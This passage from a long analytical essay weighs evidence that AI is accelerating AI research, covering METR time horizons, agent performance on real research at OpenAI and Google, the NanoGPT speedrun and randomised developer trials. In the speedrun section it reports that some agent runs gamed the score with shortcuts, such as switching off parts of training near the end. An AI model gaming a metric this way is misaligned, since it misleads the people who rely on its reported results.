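If this explanation is right, the faster growth will probably be temporary. A laboratory can increase its reinforcement learning compute much faster than its total training compute only while reinforcement learning is a small share of the total. Suppose, for illustration, that the share starts at 1%, and that reinforcement learning compute grows 30-fold a year while the total grows 4.5-fold. The share would be about 7% after one year and 44% after two. In the third year, even if the laboratory gave all its training compute to reinforcement learning, the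 amount could grow only about tenfold, and from then on it could grow no faster than the total.

Early in 2026, some forecasters used an argument of this kind to predict that horizon growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 to its pre-2024 pace of about threefold a year. METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time shows no such slowdown yet, but it is a weak test because a doubling time fitted to several years of models will barely change if growth has slowed only in the last few months. Growth on real work inside OpenAI may already be slower than METR's trend. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the company's internal 80% horizon grew much less between June and October than that trend would predict.

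The long-run trend also appears outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* examined nine benchmarks in areas including scientific reasoning, mathematics, computer use, robotics and self-driving. Time horizons differed across these areas, but they grew at rates broadly similar to the original seven-month doubling time. The study dates from July 2025, so it is better evidence about the older, slower trend than about the speed-up.

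In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters, verification and the software that surrounds a model. Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about large language models, points out that METR's chart does not show how developers achieved the gains. The objection is fair because METR measures each model together with its scaffold.

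The small amount of direct evidence in METR's own data suggests that general-purpose scaffolds matter less than the models. METR ran three models on the revised suite in both its old and new evaluation frameworks, and each model's horizon was almost the same in both. For o3, the horizons were 116 and 119 minutes. But all three models date from before mid-2025, and the comparison doesn't cover tools that developers used during training. Better tools could also lead to recursive acceleration if AI systems did much of the work of building them.

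Marcus's objection that a 50% success rate is a low bar has little bearing on the growth rate. He notes that the 80% chart has the same general shape at a lower level, and METR finds very similar trends at both success rates. His observation that Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend on the broader Epoch Capabilities Index is more relevant, because we would expect that result if recent gains were largest on tasks like METR's.

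### How the horizon can bend upward while progress stays steady

Even if none of these inputs had changed, the doubling time could have shortened because of how the horizon relates to skill. A system that could complete tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon but finite skill. To reach that point, the horizon has to grow faster than any exponential at some stage.

In a simple model, an agent makes unrecoverable mistakes at a constant rate λ per hour of task length. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then exp(−λt), and its 50% horizon is ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ. Suppose the first version makes 10 such mistakes per 100 hours and each later version makes 2 fewer than the one before.

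| Version | Unrecoverable mistakes per 100 hours | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.9 hours |
| 2 | 8 | 8.7 hours |
| 3 | 6 | 11.6 hours |
| 4 | 4 | 17 hours |
| 5 | 2 | 35 hours |
| 6 | 0 | No limit |

Every version improves by the same amount, yet the last two steps look like explosive growth. Real agents don't follow this model closely, and their success declines more gradually with task length than it implies. But the basic idea is plausible for any agent that learns to notice and repair its own errors. Someone who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year project without twice the ability.

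The curve in this example is a hyperbola. When METR compared curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than either a hyperbola or a straight line. That is good evidence that the horizon was not heading towards infinity at a finite date during those years. It is weaker evidence about later models, for which an effect of this kind would matter most. The reanalysis that disputes METR's 80% horizons also argues that the data cannot distinguish between possible trajectories.

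The scale may also have exaggerated growth at short task lengths, because of the nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes. Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes is 5.7 doublings longer, and 2.3 of those doublings, about 40%, lie below 30 minutes. A trend that starts in 2024 therefore begins in the range where doublings were easiest. This could explain part of the gap between METR's estimates for different starting years, even if the underlying rate of progress did not change.

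The effect should have faded once frontier models' horizons passed 30 minutes, which had happened by the end of 2024. So it cannot explain the rapid growth in 2025 and 2026, when the record horizon rose from one hour to at least twelve in about a year.

### What a straight line leaves open

A steady exponential, which appears as a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart, could occur with or without AI contributing to research. Feedback can produce exponential growth at a constant rate, as when interest in a bank account earns more interest. Task horizons could grow this way if an AI system's contribution to research increased in proportion to its horizon. They could also grow exponentially without any feedback, driven entirely by compute that laboratories buy at an exponentially growing rate.

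AI could also be keeping straight a trend that would otherwise bend downward. Suppose each doubling of the horizon takes 10% more research than the one before, because the easier improvements come first. If AI also raises the laboratory's research output by 10% with each doubling, the doubling time stays at four months. Without AI's help, the doubling time would grow to almost eight months after seven more doublings. By then AI would account for about half the rate of progress, even though the trend on the chart would not have changed.

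A steady trend in 2026 is therefore evidence against gradual recursive acceleration only if the other inputs to research kept growing as before and new improvements did not become much harder to find. The horizon series cannot show whether either condition held, because it measures only how capable each model was on METR's tasks. Separating AI's share of the gain requires evidence from inside the laboratories about how much of the research AI did.

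## Do long horizons on test tasks carry over to real AI research?

METR measures horizons on tasks that have clear instructions, no project history to learn, and a result that a program can score. Much of AI research has none of these features, and the evidence to late 2026 shows that agents do considerably worse on it. Whether they also improve more slowly on such research matters even more for recursive acceleration. A constant gap would only delay the effect of longer horizons, but a growing gap could delay it for a very long time.

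### What the test tasks leave out

Witkin's critique, *Against the METR graph*, begins with differences between test tasks and real work that Kwa and colleagues had themselves listed. A program scores the tasks, so they rarely call for value judgements. Few require using a scarce resource sparingly, and very few penalize a mistake. In an AI lab, researchers compete for compute to run experiments, and an error in a large training run can be expensive.

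A test can be easier than the real job and still track progress towards it, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. But the choice of tasks may make progress look faster than it is. METR mostly writes tasks that current models can't do but might manage in one or two years, so the suite probably contains few tasks that AI will be slow to learn.

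Outside the suite, the time a task takes humans can be a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, partly because of the models' poor perception. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, although the price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes. The METR researcher who reports this can't explain it. A time horizon means very little for any kind of work in which length doesn't predict difficulty.

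### Messy tasks and finished work

Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of unrealistic tasks by scoring HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for messiness. They gave each task one point for each of 16 features of real work it had, such as a limited resource or a need to coordinate in real time. The average task scored 3.2, and none scored above 8. Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict, and each extra point lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points.

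Writing a good research paper would score an estimated 9 to 15 for messiness. Even at 9, the relationship between messiness and success would put the success rate almost 50 percentage points below that on an average task of the same length. This is an extrapolation, because no task in the suite is that messy. Within the narrow range of messiness that the suite covers, however, agents improved at similar rates on the messier and cleaner tasks.

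Another problem with automatic scoring is that code can pass its tests and still be unusable as written. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but reviewers who judged the work as a whole found nothing the projects could accept without changes. Common faults were inadequate tests, inadequate documentation and poor code quality.

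METR cites this work as evidence that performance drops substantially under whole-work scoring. The sample is small and the model dates from early 2025, so the size of the drop may be very different for current agents. An agent with a 0% acceptance rate can still be useful, since repairing its code may take less time than writing it from scratch. But a person has to make the repairs, and a benchmark that counts the task as complete leaves out that person's time.

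### Research that needs judgement

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues examined abilities relevant to speeding up AI research, including some that depend on judgement. In one task, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems and METR's researchers score the design. Designing evaluations is part of AI research because a laboratory has to decide what to measure before it can tell whether a new method helps.

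Newsroom America, summarising coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that models were "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations a year earlier, while newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". It also reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both statements can be true only if a design can reach the bar without being useful, and the article does not define the bar. The ratings are better evidence of change because they compare models a year apart. By those ratings, the newest models' work is borderline acceptable, which is far from good enough for a laboratory to hand the job over to them.

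In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Philosophy is far from machine learning, but researchers need a similar skill to review proposals that no quick experiment can settle. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Each measurement takes experts' time, and a rating such as "borderline" has no natural unit, so progress can't be measured as a doubling every few months.

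*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI agents on complete research questions. The questions came from still-unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both case studies. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave similar results.

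Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and authors may favour the approach they took themselves. The results are still informative because METR's tasks mainly test engineering, and in these cases, agents that could do all the engineering did not produce research that specialists would accept.

### How much improvement a dollar buys

Pass-or-fail scores also leave out the cost of the work, which matters because AI research uses so much computing power. METR (July 2026) proposed the expenditure horizon for research problems with a numerical score, such as making a training program run faster. It is the budget at which an agent and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

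In symbols, let A(x) and H(x) be the improvements that x dollars buy from the agent and from people. The expenditure horizon is the positive budget x* at which

A(x*) = H(x*).

Such a point exists because agents have tended to make quick gains and then stall. METR explains this with what it calls an apple-picking model, in which agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. They find these easily, but a second run adds little because the first has already found them. In this model, an agent's advantage is reduced by earlier work by agents but not by earlier work by people.

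The expenditure horizon is well defined only while agents' returns diminish faster than people's. METR notes that if this stopped being true across frontier AI research, that research would be automated by many definitions.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. These training runs are tiny compared with frontier training, but methods from the contest can carry over. Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a model's weights during training, began there and has since become widely used.

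To estimate the human cost of a speed-up, METR interviewed two prolific contributors and had a language model judge the effort behind recent entries. Both methods gave about 16 hours of labour for each 1% speed-up, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. A budget of x dollars therefore buys a speed-up of roughly x/2,500 percent, or about 4% for $10,000.

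METR then ran agents six times, starting from the contest's 78th record, a training time of about 86 seconds. Each run had a budget cap of $10,000.

- GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR tested the final programs again. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that keeps its best result from many trials will seem to improve even if it has found nothing. The expenditure horizon in such a case is $0.
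- GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The longest expenditure horizon was about $3,300, a budget that would buy a 1.3% speed-up from people.

With the full $10,000, people would have achieved more than twice as much as the best agent. The longest horizon is also small compared with the estimated $250,000 of human effort spent on the speedrun. METR concludes that agents working alone have had no dramatic effect on progress in the speedrun.

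The comparison may be unfair to the agents. The $2,500 covers only labour, while experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, partly because METR gave the agents continuous access to expensive hardware. METR argues that a cheaper set-up would not change the expenditure horizons dramatically and would probably not raise the maximum speed-up.

An error in the human price would affect the horizon more than the measured improvement. If people needed $5,000 for each 1% improvement, an agent whose gains levelled off at 1.5% would have a horizon of $7,500, although its speedup of the program would still be the same 1.5%.

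The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the better models' changes could go into the project, but described most of them as adjustments to existing settings. Some runs contained shortcuts that improved the score without being useful, such as switching off parts of the training just before the end.

METR's result is out of date as a measure of the best models. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a related contest for training algorithms. It scores each model by the share of a gap it closed. Opus 4.8's best validated result was 39%, Opus 5's was 54% and Fable 5's was 82%. These results suggest that the newest models would have longer expenditure horizons than any METR measured in July, although the percentages can't be converted into dollars.

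Problems like NanoGPT also suit agents unusually well. They have one agreed score, and a run takes less than two minutes, whereas researchers may need millions of dollars of compute to find out whether a method works on a frontier model. The measure does not cover people and agents working together, which is how most laboratories use AI.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Google

Laboratories can observe that combination directly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to examine tasks that researchers had given to coding agents. The classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably removed much of the open-ended work where success is hardest to judge.

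Success rates generally rose between January and July at several task lengths. But over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, although OpenAI saw researchers delegate longer and more demanding work over time.

In November, another post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, reported how often agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's post and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

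| Kind of work | Agents' estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Some of this spread may reflect task length, since checking on a training run probably takes less time than writing the software that serves a model to customers. Even so, a single horizon would be a poor summary of agents that are reliable at one part of research and fail three times out of four at another. TechRadar also reports that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes people must correct.

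In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet that definition without being reliable. In October, agents still failed at about two thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks, and success rates fall as tasks get longer.

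Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but for only one period. The chart can help show how far real work lags behind the benchmarks, but not whether the gap is growing.

### Is the gap between tests and real work growing?

Naam, a technology writer and investor, argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the well-known horizon charts badly overstate both how capable agents are and how fast they improve. Using data from Google and OpenAI, he puts the 80% horizon on real research at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI, or roughly six and nine hours.

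Part of this gap comes from the different ways of measuring human time. METR times skilled outsiders, and the contractors in Kwa and colleagues' comparison took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of the company's own researchers would need, adjusting for that difference would shrink a 33-fold gap to roughly two- to sevenfold. Naam allows for a factor of up to ten and argues that the gaps are still too large. The contractor comparison used only a few issues from one repository, so either view could be right.

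Naam's benchmark horizons are uncertain too. They are predictions from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not direct measurements by METR. The reanalysis also estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high. If this is correct, much of Naam's gap comes from how METR fits its curve and would exist even if real research were exactly like the test tasks.

Horizons of 9 and 16 minutes also fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI. If in-house tasks follow the same pattern, the success rate changes little across that range, so a small error in it can move the 80% horizon by many minutes.

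None of this removes the gap, but a gap of constant size would not affect growth. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real research would be about a year and a half behind the benchmark at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, and would progress at the same rate. ErnestScribbler similarly found that systematic errors in human times could shift the horizons in METR's data by a factor of 2.3, while every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

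The slow growth of OpenAI's internal 80% horizon between June and October is therefore the more important part of Naam's case. The November figures allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. In October, agents succeeded on 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours, whereas in March they had succeeded on 23% of tasks half as long. So the length of task at which they succeed about a quarter to a third of the time more than doubled in seven months.

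METR's formula gives an estimate for other success rates. If the typical task lengths in the two groups are the geometric midpoints of their ranges, 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, then each month's two success rates determine that month's curve.

| Estimate from OpenAI's success rates | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
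| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Naam's claim holds at an 80% success rate but is much weaker at 50%. At METR's pace, horizons would have grown almost fourfold in seven months. OpenAI's 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, so the gap widened by about half. At 80%, the gap tripled. These estimates rest on only four percentages, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks used to estimate them, so the 19-month figure is especially uncertain.

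A modest number of impossible tasks would considerably lower the measured 80% horizon and slow its growth. If one task in ten had no solution, an agent would have to complete 89% of the solvable tasks to score 80% overall. Correcting for this raises the October 80% horizon from 16 to 26 minutes and cuts its doubling time from 19 months to about 9. The doubling time of the 50% horizon falls only from 5 months to a little over 4. METR tries to exclude ambiguous and impossible tasks from its suite, but real requests can be either, and such requests hold down the 80% horizon more as agents get better at everything else.

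Changes in what researchers delegate could also distort the trend. If they give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, success rates will understate the progress. They may also learn to write clearer requests and to avoid tasks that agents usually fail, which would make success rates overstate it. METR avoids both problems by giving every model the same tasks. A laboratory could do the same by running each new model on a fixed set of past research requests.

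An agent starting from a 16-minute horizon would need a little over nine doublings to reach tasks that take a person a month of full-time work. That would take less than three years at METR's pace and about fourteen years at one doubling every 19 months. Seven months of data from one company cannot support a forecast that long, but they are enough to make it unsafe to apply METR's growth rate directly to unsupervised research.

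How much the 80% horizon matters depends on whether people check the agent's work. A researcher who can quickly spot and discard failed attempts may benefit from an agent that succeeds half the time, so the gradual version of recursive acceleration could proceed with agents like those of October 2026. Full automation needs much greater reliability. If an agent gets each step of a ten-step project right 80% of the time and nobody catches its mistakes, it will complete the project only about 11% of the time.

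## What do controlled experiments show about how much AI speeds up developers?

A developer who finishes a task quickly with AI might have finished it quickly anyway. People tend to use AI on tasks that suit it, so comparing work done with and without AI mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of that choice. Randomly choosing which tasks allow AI separates the two effects. With enough tasks, both groups should contain a similar mix of easy and hard ones, so a clear difference in average time is probably due to AI.

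Most early trials found benefits. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks and the less experienced gained most. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes the results of controlled experiments as "mostly but not uniformly positive". The results are also hard to combine because studies measure productivity in different ways. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 indicators of productivity in the literature, of which a single study typically uses five.

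*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out weaknesses in the earlier trials. A count of completed tasks can rise because developers split their work into smaller pieces. Some trials avoided this by timing people on a set exercise, such as writing a basic web server, but these exercises are a poor guide to work on a large existing program. Most of the trials also used models weaker than GPT-4. Becker and colleagues, who work at METR, timed experienced developers on their own work.

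### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

The trial recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real bug reports and feature requests to work on, splitting longer jobs into pieces of at most two hours where possible. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. If so, they could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported the time they spent, including any revisions after another developer reviewed the code.

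They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation left over. The percentage change in time is then e^β − 1. Including the forecast adjusts for difficulty, and it can't bias the result because developers made it before the coin flip. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes compared with 106. A raw comparison of average times would have put them at 34% longer.

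After the adjustment, tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Strictly, this is the effect of allowing developers to use AI, since those with permission used none in about a sixth of the recordings that the researchers examined in detail.

### Why the tools slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects so well that they needed little help, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large and complex. Much of what a developer needed to know, such as which odd-looking line of code had to stay to support older data, was not written down. The tools were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking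 and cleaning up its output, plus another 4% waiting for it. Finally, the developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it when it didn't help.

METR's time horizons give another reason to expect Claude 3.7 Sonnet to struggle with the trial's tasks. The model had a 50% horizon of about one hour, while the average task took two hours, even for developers who already knew the project. If outsiders would have needed 5 to 18 times as long, as in the comparison by Kwa and colleagues, a typical task would have counted as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale, far beyond what the model could usually do alone.

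The researchers found evidence against six explanations for the slowdown, most of them possible flaws in the experiment. Developers used AI when it was forbidden in only 3 of 54 recordings. On the same tasks, the slowdown was 25% when time was measured from the recordings and 24% when it was measured from the developers' reports. Among developers who finished everything they had committed to, the slowdown was 21%.

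The evidence on the other nine factors, including inexperience with the tools, was mixed or missing. Developers did not improve noticeably over their first 50 hours with Cursor, but the only one with more than 50 hours was faster with AI. One developer is too few to show that practice was the cause, and the trial was generally too small to compare subgroups reliably.

One participant, who maintains a JavaScript project that imitates much of a web browser, had 19 tasks in the trial. He found that the agent ignored the project's style despite many nearby examples, wrote code from outdated knowledge of web standards instead of following the current text, and got stuck in loops over trivial formatting errors. He doubted that more practice would have helped much. He had more hope for running several agents at once and reviewing their work as it arrived, which the trial wasn't designed to measure.

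Most of the work took place in February and March 2025, so the slowdown applies to the tools of that time. It also comes from a setting where AI had unusually little to add. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or unfamiliar code. AI laboratories have both kinds of work, since researchers write short experimental programs from scratch and a few engineers work on large internal systems they know intimately.

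### Feeling faster while working more slowly

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off. On average, 34 economists predicted a 39% reduction and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged how much difference AI made. This is harder to learn from experience, because nobody does the same task both ways and compares the times.

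Working with AI may also feel quicker than it is. Some developers said it took less effort, and the browser maintainer found repetitive jobs more engaging when he made a game of getting the agent to do everything. More than two thirds of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial, but this isn't evidence that it saved them time, because they may have had other good reasons.

A similar gap appears outside software. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), 600 people predicted how AI would affect the time needed for various tasks, and another 1,001 did the tasks with or without GPT-4o. The first group overestimated the benefits on simple tasks. Because they didn't do the tasks themselves, the study can't show whether doing them would have corrected their predictions. In METR's trial, weeks of experience barely corrected the developers' predictions.

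### The second experiment

METR began a new experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports data from more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. Developers again chose their own tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

To compare the results with claims of "2x" productivity, one has to convert changes in time to speed-up factors. If S is the change in time, the factor is

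speed-up = 1 / (1 + S)

so 18% less time means 1/0.82, or 1.22 times the speed. The phrase "56% faster", which appears in accounts of one early trial, shows why this matters. It could mean 56% less time, a factor of 2.27, or 56% more speed, a factor of 1.56.

| Estimate | Change in time (95% interval) | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32x |
| First trial, developers' later belief | −20% | 1.25x |
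| First trial, measured | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
| Second experiment, returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
| Second experiment, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

Neither of the new results rules out a slowdown. The change between the two experiments could matter more for recursive acceleration, because it bears on how much more a better model helps. The measured speed multiplier from AI rose 45% in less than a year, from 0.84x to 1.22x, but the first figure covers all 16 original developers and the second covers only the 10 who came back, on different tasks and for less pay. METR thinks AI probably did help developers more by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

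### Which way the errors run

METR is mainly concerned that many developers no longer want to work without AI. As agents such as Claude Code and Codex spread during 2025, a growing share of developers declined to do half of their tasks without AI. If AI helps those developers most, the experiment misses the largest speed-ups and its estimate of the benefit is too low. This depends on developers knowing roughly how much AI helps them compared with other developers. The first trial showed that developers misjudged the average speed-up, but they could still be right about who benefits more.

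Of the developers who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Leaving out such tasks also makes the measured benefit too small.

METR argues that the bias is limited because only a minority of developers and tasks are missing, but leaving out even a few tasks can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth, like the one above, that AI cuts from 20 hours to two. With all ten included, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, or by 47%. If each task counts equally, as in the first trial's equation, the average reduction is 21%. Without the tenth task, the measured reduction is zero.

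The drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made both problems worse. Developers who dislike working without AI have less reason to do it for $50, which again probably lowered the measured benefit. Some of the difference between the two experiments could also come from who was willing to take part at each rate.

When developers run several agents at once, the task times they report can make AI look either slower or faster than it is. For example, a task might take 50 minutes by hand. With an agent, it might take 10 minutes to give instructions and check the result, plus 50 minutes of waiting, during which the developer works on something else. If the developer reports the full hour, AI appears to increase the task time by 20%. If they report only the 10 minutes, AI appears to cut it by 80%, but this ignores any time lost in switching between tasks. METR says only that times reported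 for this kind of work are unreliable.

Unfinished tasks are another problem, though METR considers this one less severe. Some developers were less likely to complete tasks without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If developers mainly abandon the long tasks, the measured time without AI is too short, and the study underestimates AI's benefit. Some developers also said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, so the time comparison could miss benefits, such as extra tests and documentation, or drawbacks, such as worse code.

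METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit to these developers. This is reasonable because most of the errors make the estimates too low, but the data can't show by how much.

### Time saved is not the same as value gained

Even if a trial were missing no tasks, researchers would still have to decide which tasks to count. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes between the work people did before AI and the work they choose once they have it. Suppose an engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change, and the engineer switches to four documents and eight code changes a day.

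The old workload would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33x. The new workload would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 1.5x. The gain in value lies between the two, because the engineer benefits from making more code changes now that they take less time, but values the extra changes less than the original ones. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises by a factor of 1.41.

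The gaps between the three figures widen as AI improves. If a code change that used to take five hours now takes one, the figures are 1.67x, 2.24x and 3x. This ordering assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time accordingly, which the first trial gives reason to doubt.

In METR's second experiment, developers who held back tasks suited to AI shifted the sample towards the kind of work they did before AI. Some of the omitted tasks may have been ones they would never have done by hand, so a 90% time saving on those tasks would exaggerate the gain. This weakens but doesn't eliminate the case that the experiment missed a very large benefit. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word doesn't specify the study design, the quantity being estimated or the direction of the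 effect.

### What could replace the experiment

METR lists six lines of research it might pursue instead. Each solves some of these problems at the cost of others.

| Approach | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay | More people accept working without AI | Little evidence about long projects |
| Fixed tasks chosen by the researchers | Developers cannot hold back tasks | Tasks may not resemble their real work |
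| Random assignment of whole developers | Less reason to hold back particular tasks | More refusals, and less statistical precision |
| Records of ordinary AI use | Includes the heaviest users | No comparison group |
| Questionnaires | Cheap, and open to people who refuse trials | Relies on guesses about work without AI |
| Tests of agents working alone | Repeatable with every new model | Leaves out the person using the agent |

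Randomly assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI would come closest to measuring how AI changes a person's output, because developers could reorganise their work around it. But half of the participants would have to give up AI entirely, which many developers now refuse to do. The estimate would also be less precise, because 57 developers would provide only 57 random assignments instead of more than 800.

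METR tried one version of the fourth approach in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). A language model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true benefit. They cover only tasks for which people chose to use AI. Epoch AI also notes, about a similar estimate of its own, that engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

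The redesign has been slow to produce results. METR's *Investigación* lists its research up to late August 2026. The list includes a survey of 349 technical workers and the note on task substitution, but no new randomised trial of developers.

### Trials with the agents of 2026

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a trial on AI research. Five people tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 published papers in machine learning and the social sciences, using the original code where possible. Each person attempted ten papers, five by hand and five with Codex CLI, a coding agent running GPT-5.4, for a total of 50 sessions. Every paper had at least one attempt by hand and at least one with the agent.

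Sessions by hand lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with the agent, so the agent cut the time by about 53%. The true difference is probably larger, because 5 of the 25 sessions by hand reached the three-hour limit and no session with the agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, a person started the agent and it did all the work from there. A researcher could have spent most of the time in those sessions on something else, so comparing session lengths may understate the human time saved.

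All five participants co-wrote the study, and they knew when they were using AI. The trial measured speed but did not check whether the answers were right, because there was no verified answer apart from the one in each paper. With only five people and 20 papers, Nadgir and colleagues could not tell whether the benefit differed between fields.

The difference between 0.84x in METR's first trial and 2.11x here does not show progress between early 2025 and 2026, because the tasks were different. The developers in METR's trial worked on programs they had known for years. Participants in this study had to install and run unfamiliar code, and they found the agent most useful for setting up the software environment. Becker and colleagues would have expected AI to help with unfamiliar code even in 2025.

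Other recent trials are further from AI research. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), AI cut the time for a set of design tasks by about 20%, a speed-up of 1.25x. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, with 34,340 manuscripts, that tested the effect of AI feedback on drafts rather than how quickly scientists do research.

No known randomised trial has compared AI researchers carrying out original projects with and without current agents. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which discusses research largely delegated to agents, also notes the lack of controlled evaluation and relies instead on older studies of programming and customer service. Reproducing a known result leaves out choosing the question, designing the experiment and deciding what an unexpected result means, which are the parts of research where agents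 performed worst.

Such a trial might be easier to run if it compared two models, rather than AI with no AI, as Cunningham and colleagues propose. Researchers would do some projects with this year's agent and others with last year's. Fewer people would refuse to take part, since nobody would have to work without AI. The trial would directly measure how much more a better model speeds up research, but not the total benefit of AI.

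## How far can laboratories' own figures and staff surveys be trusted?

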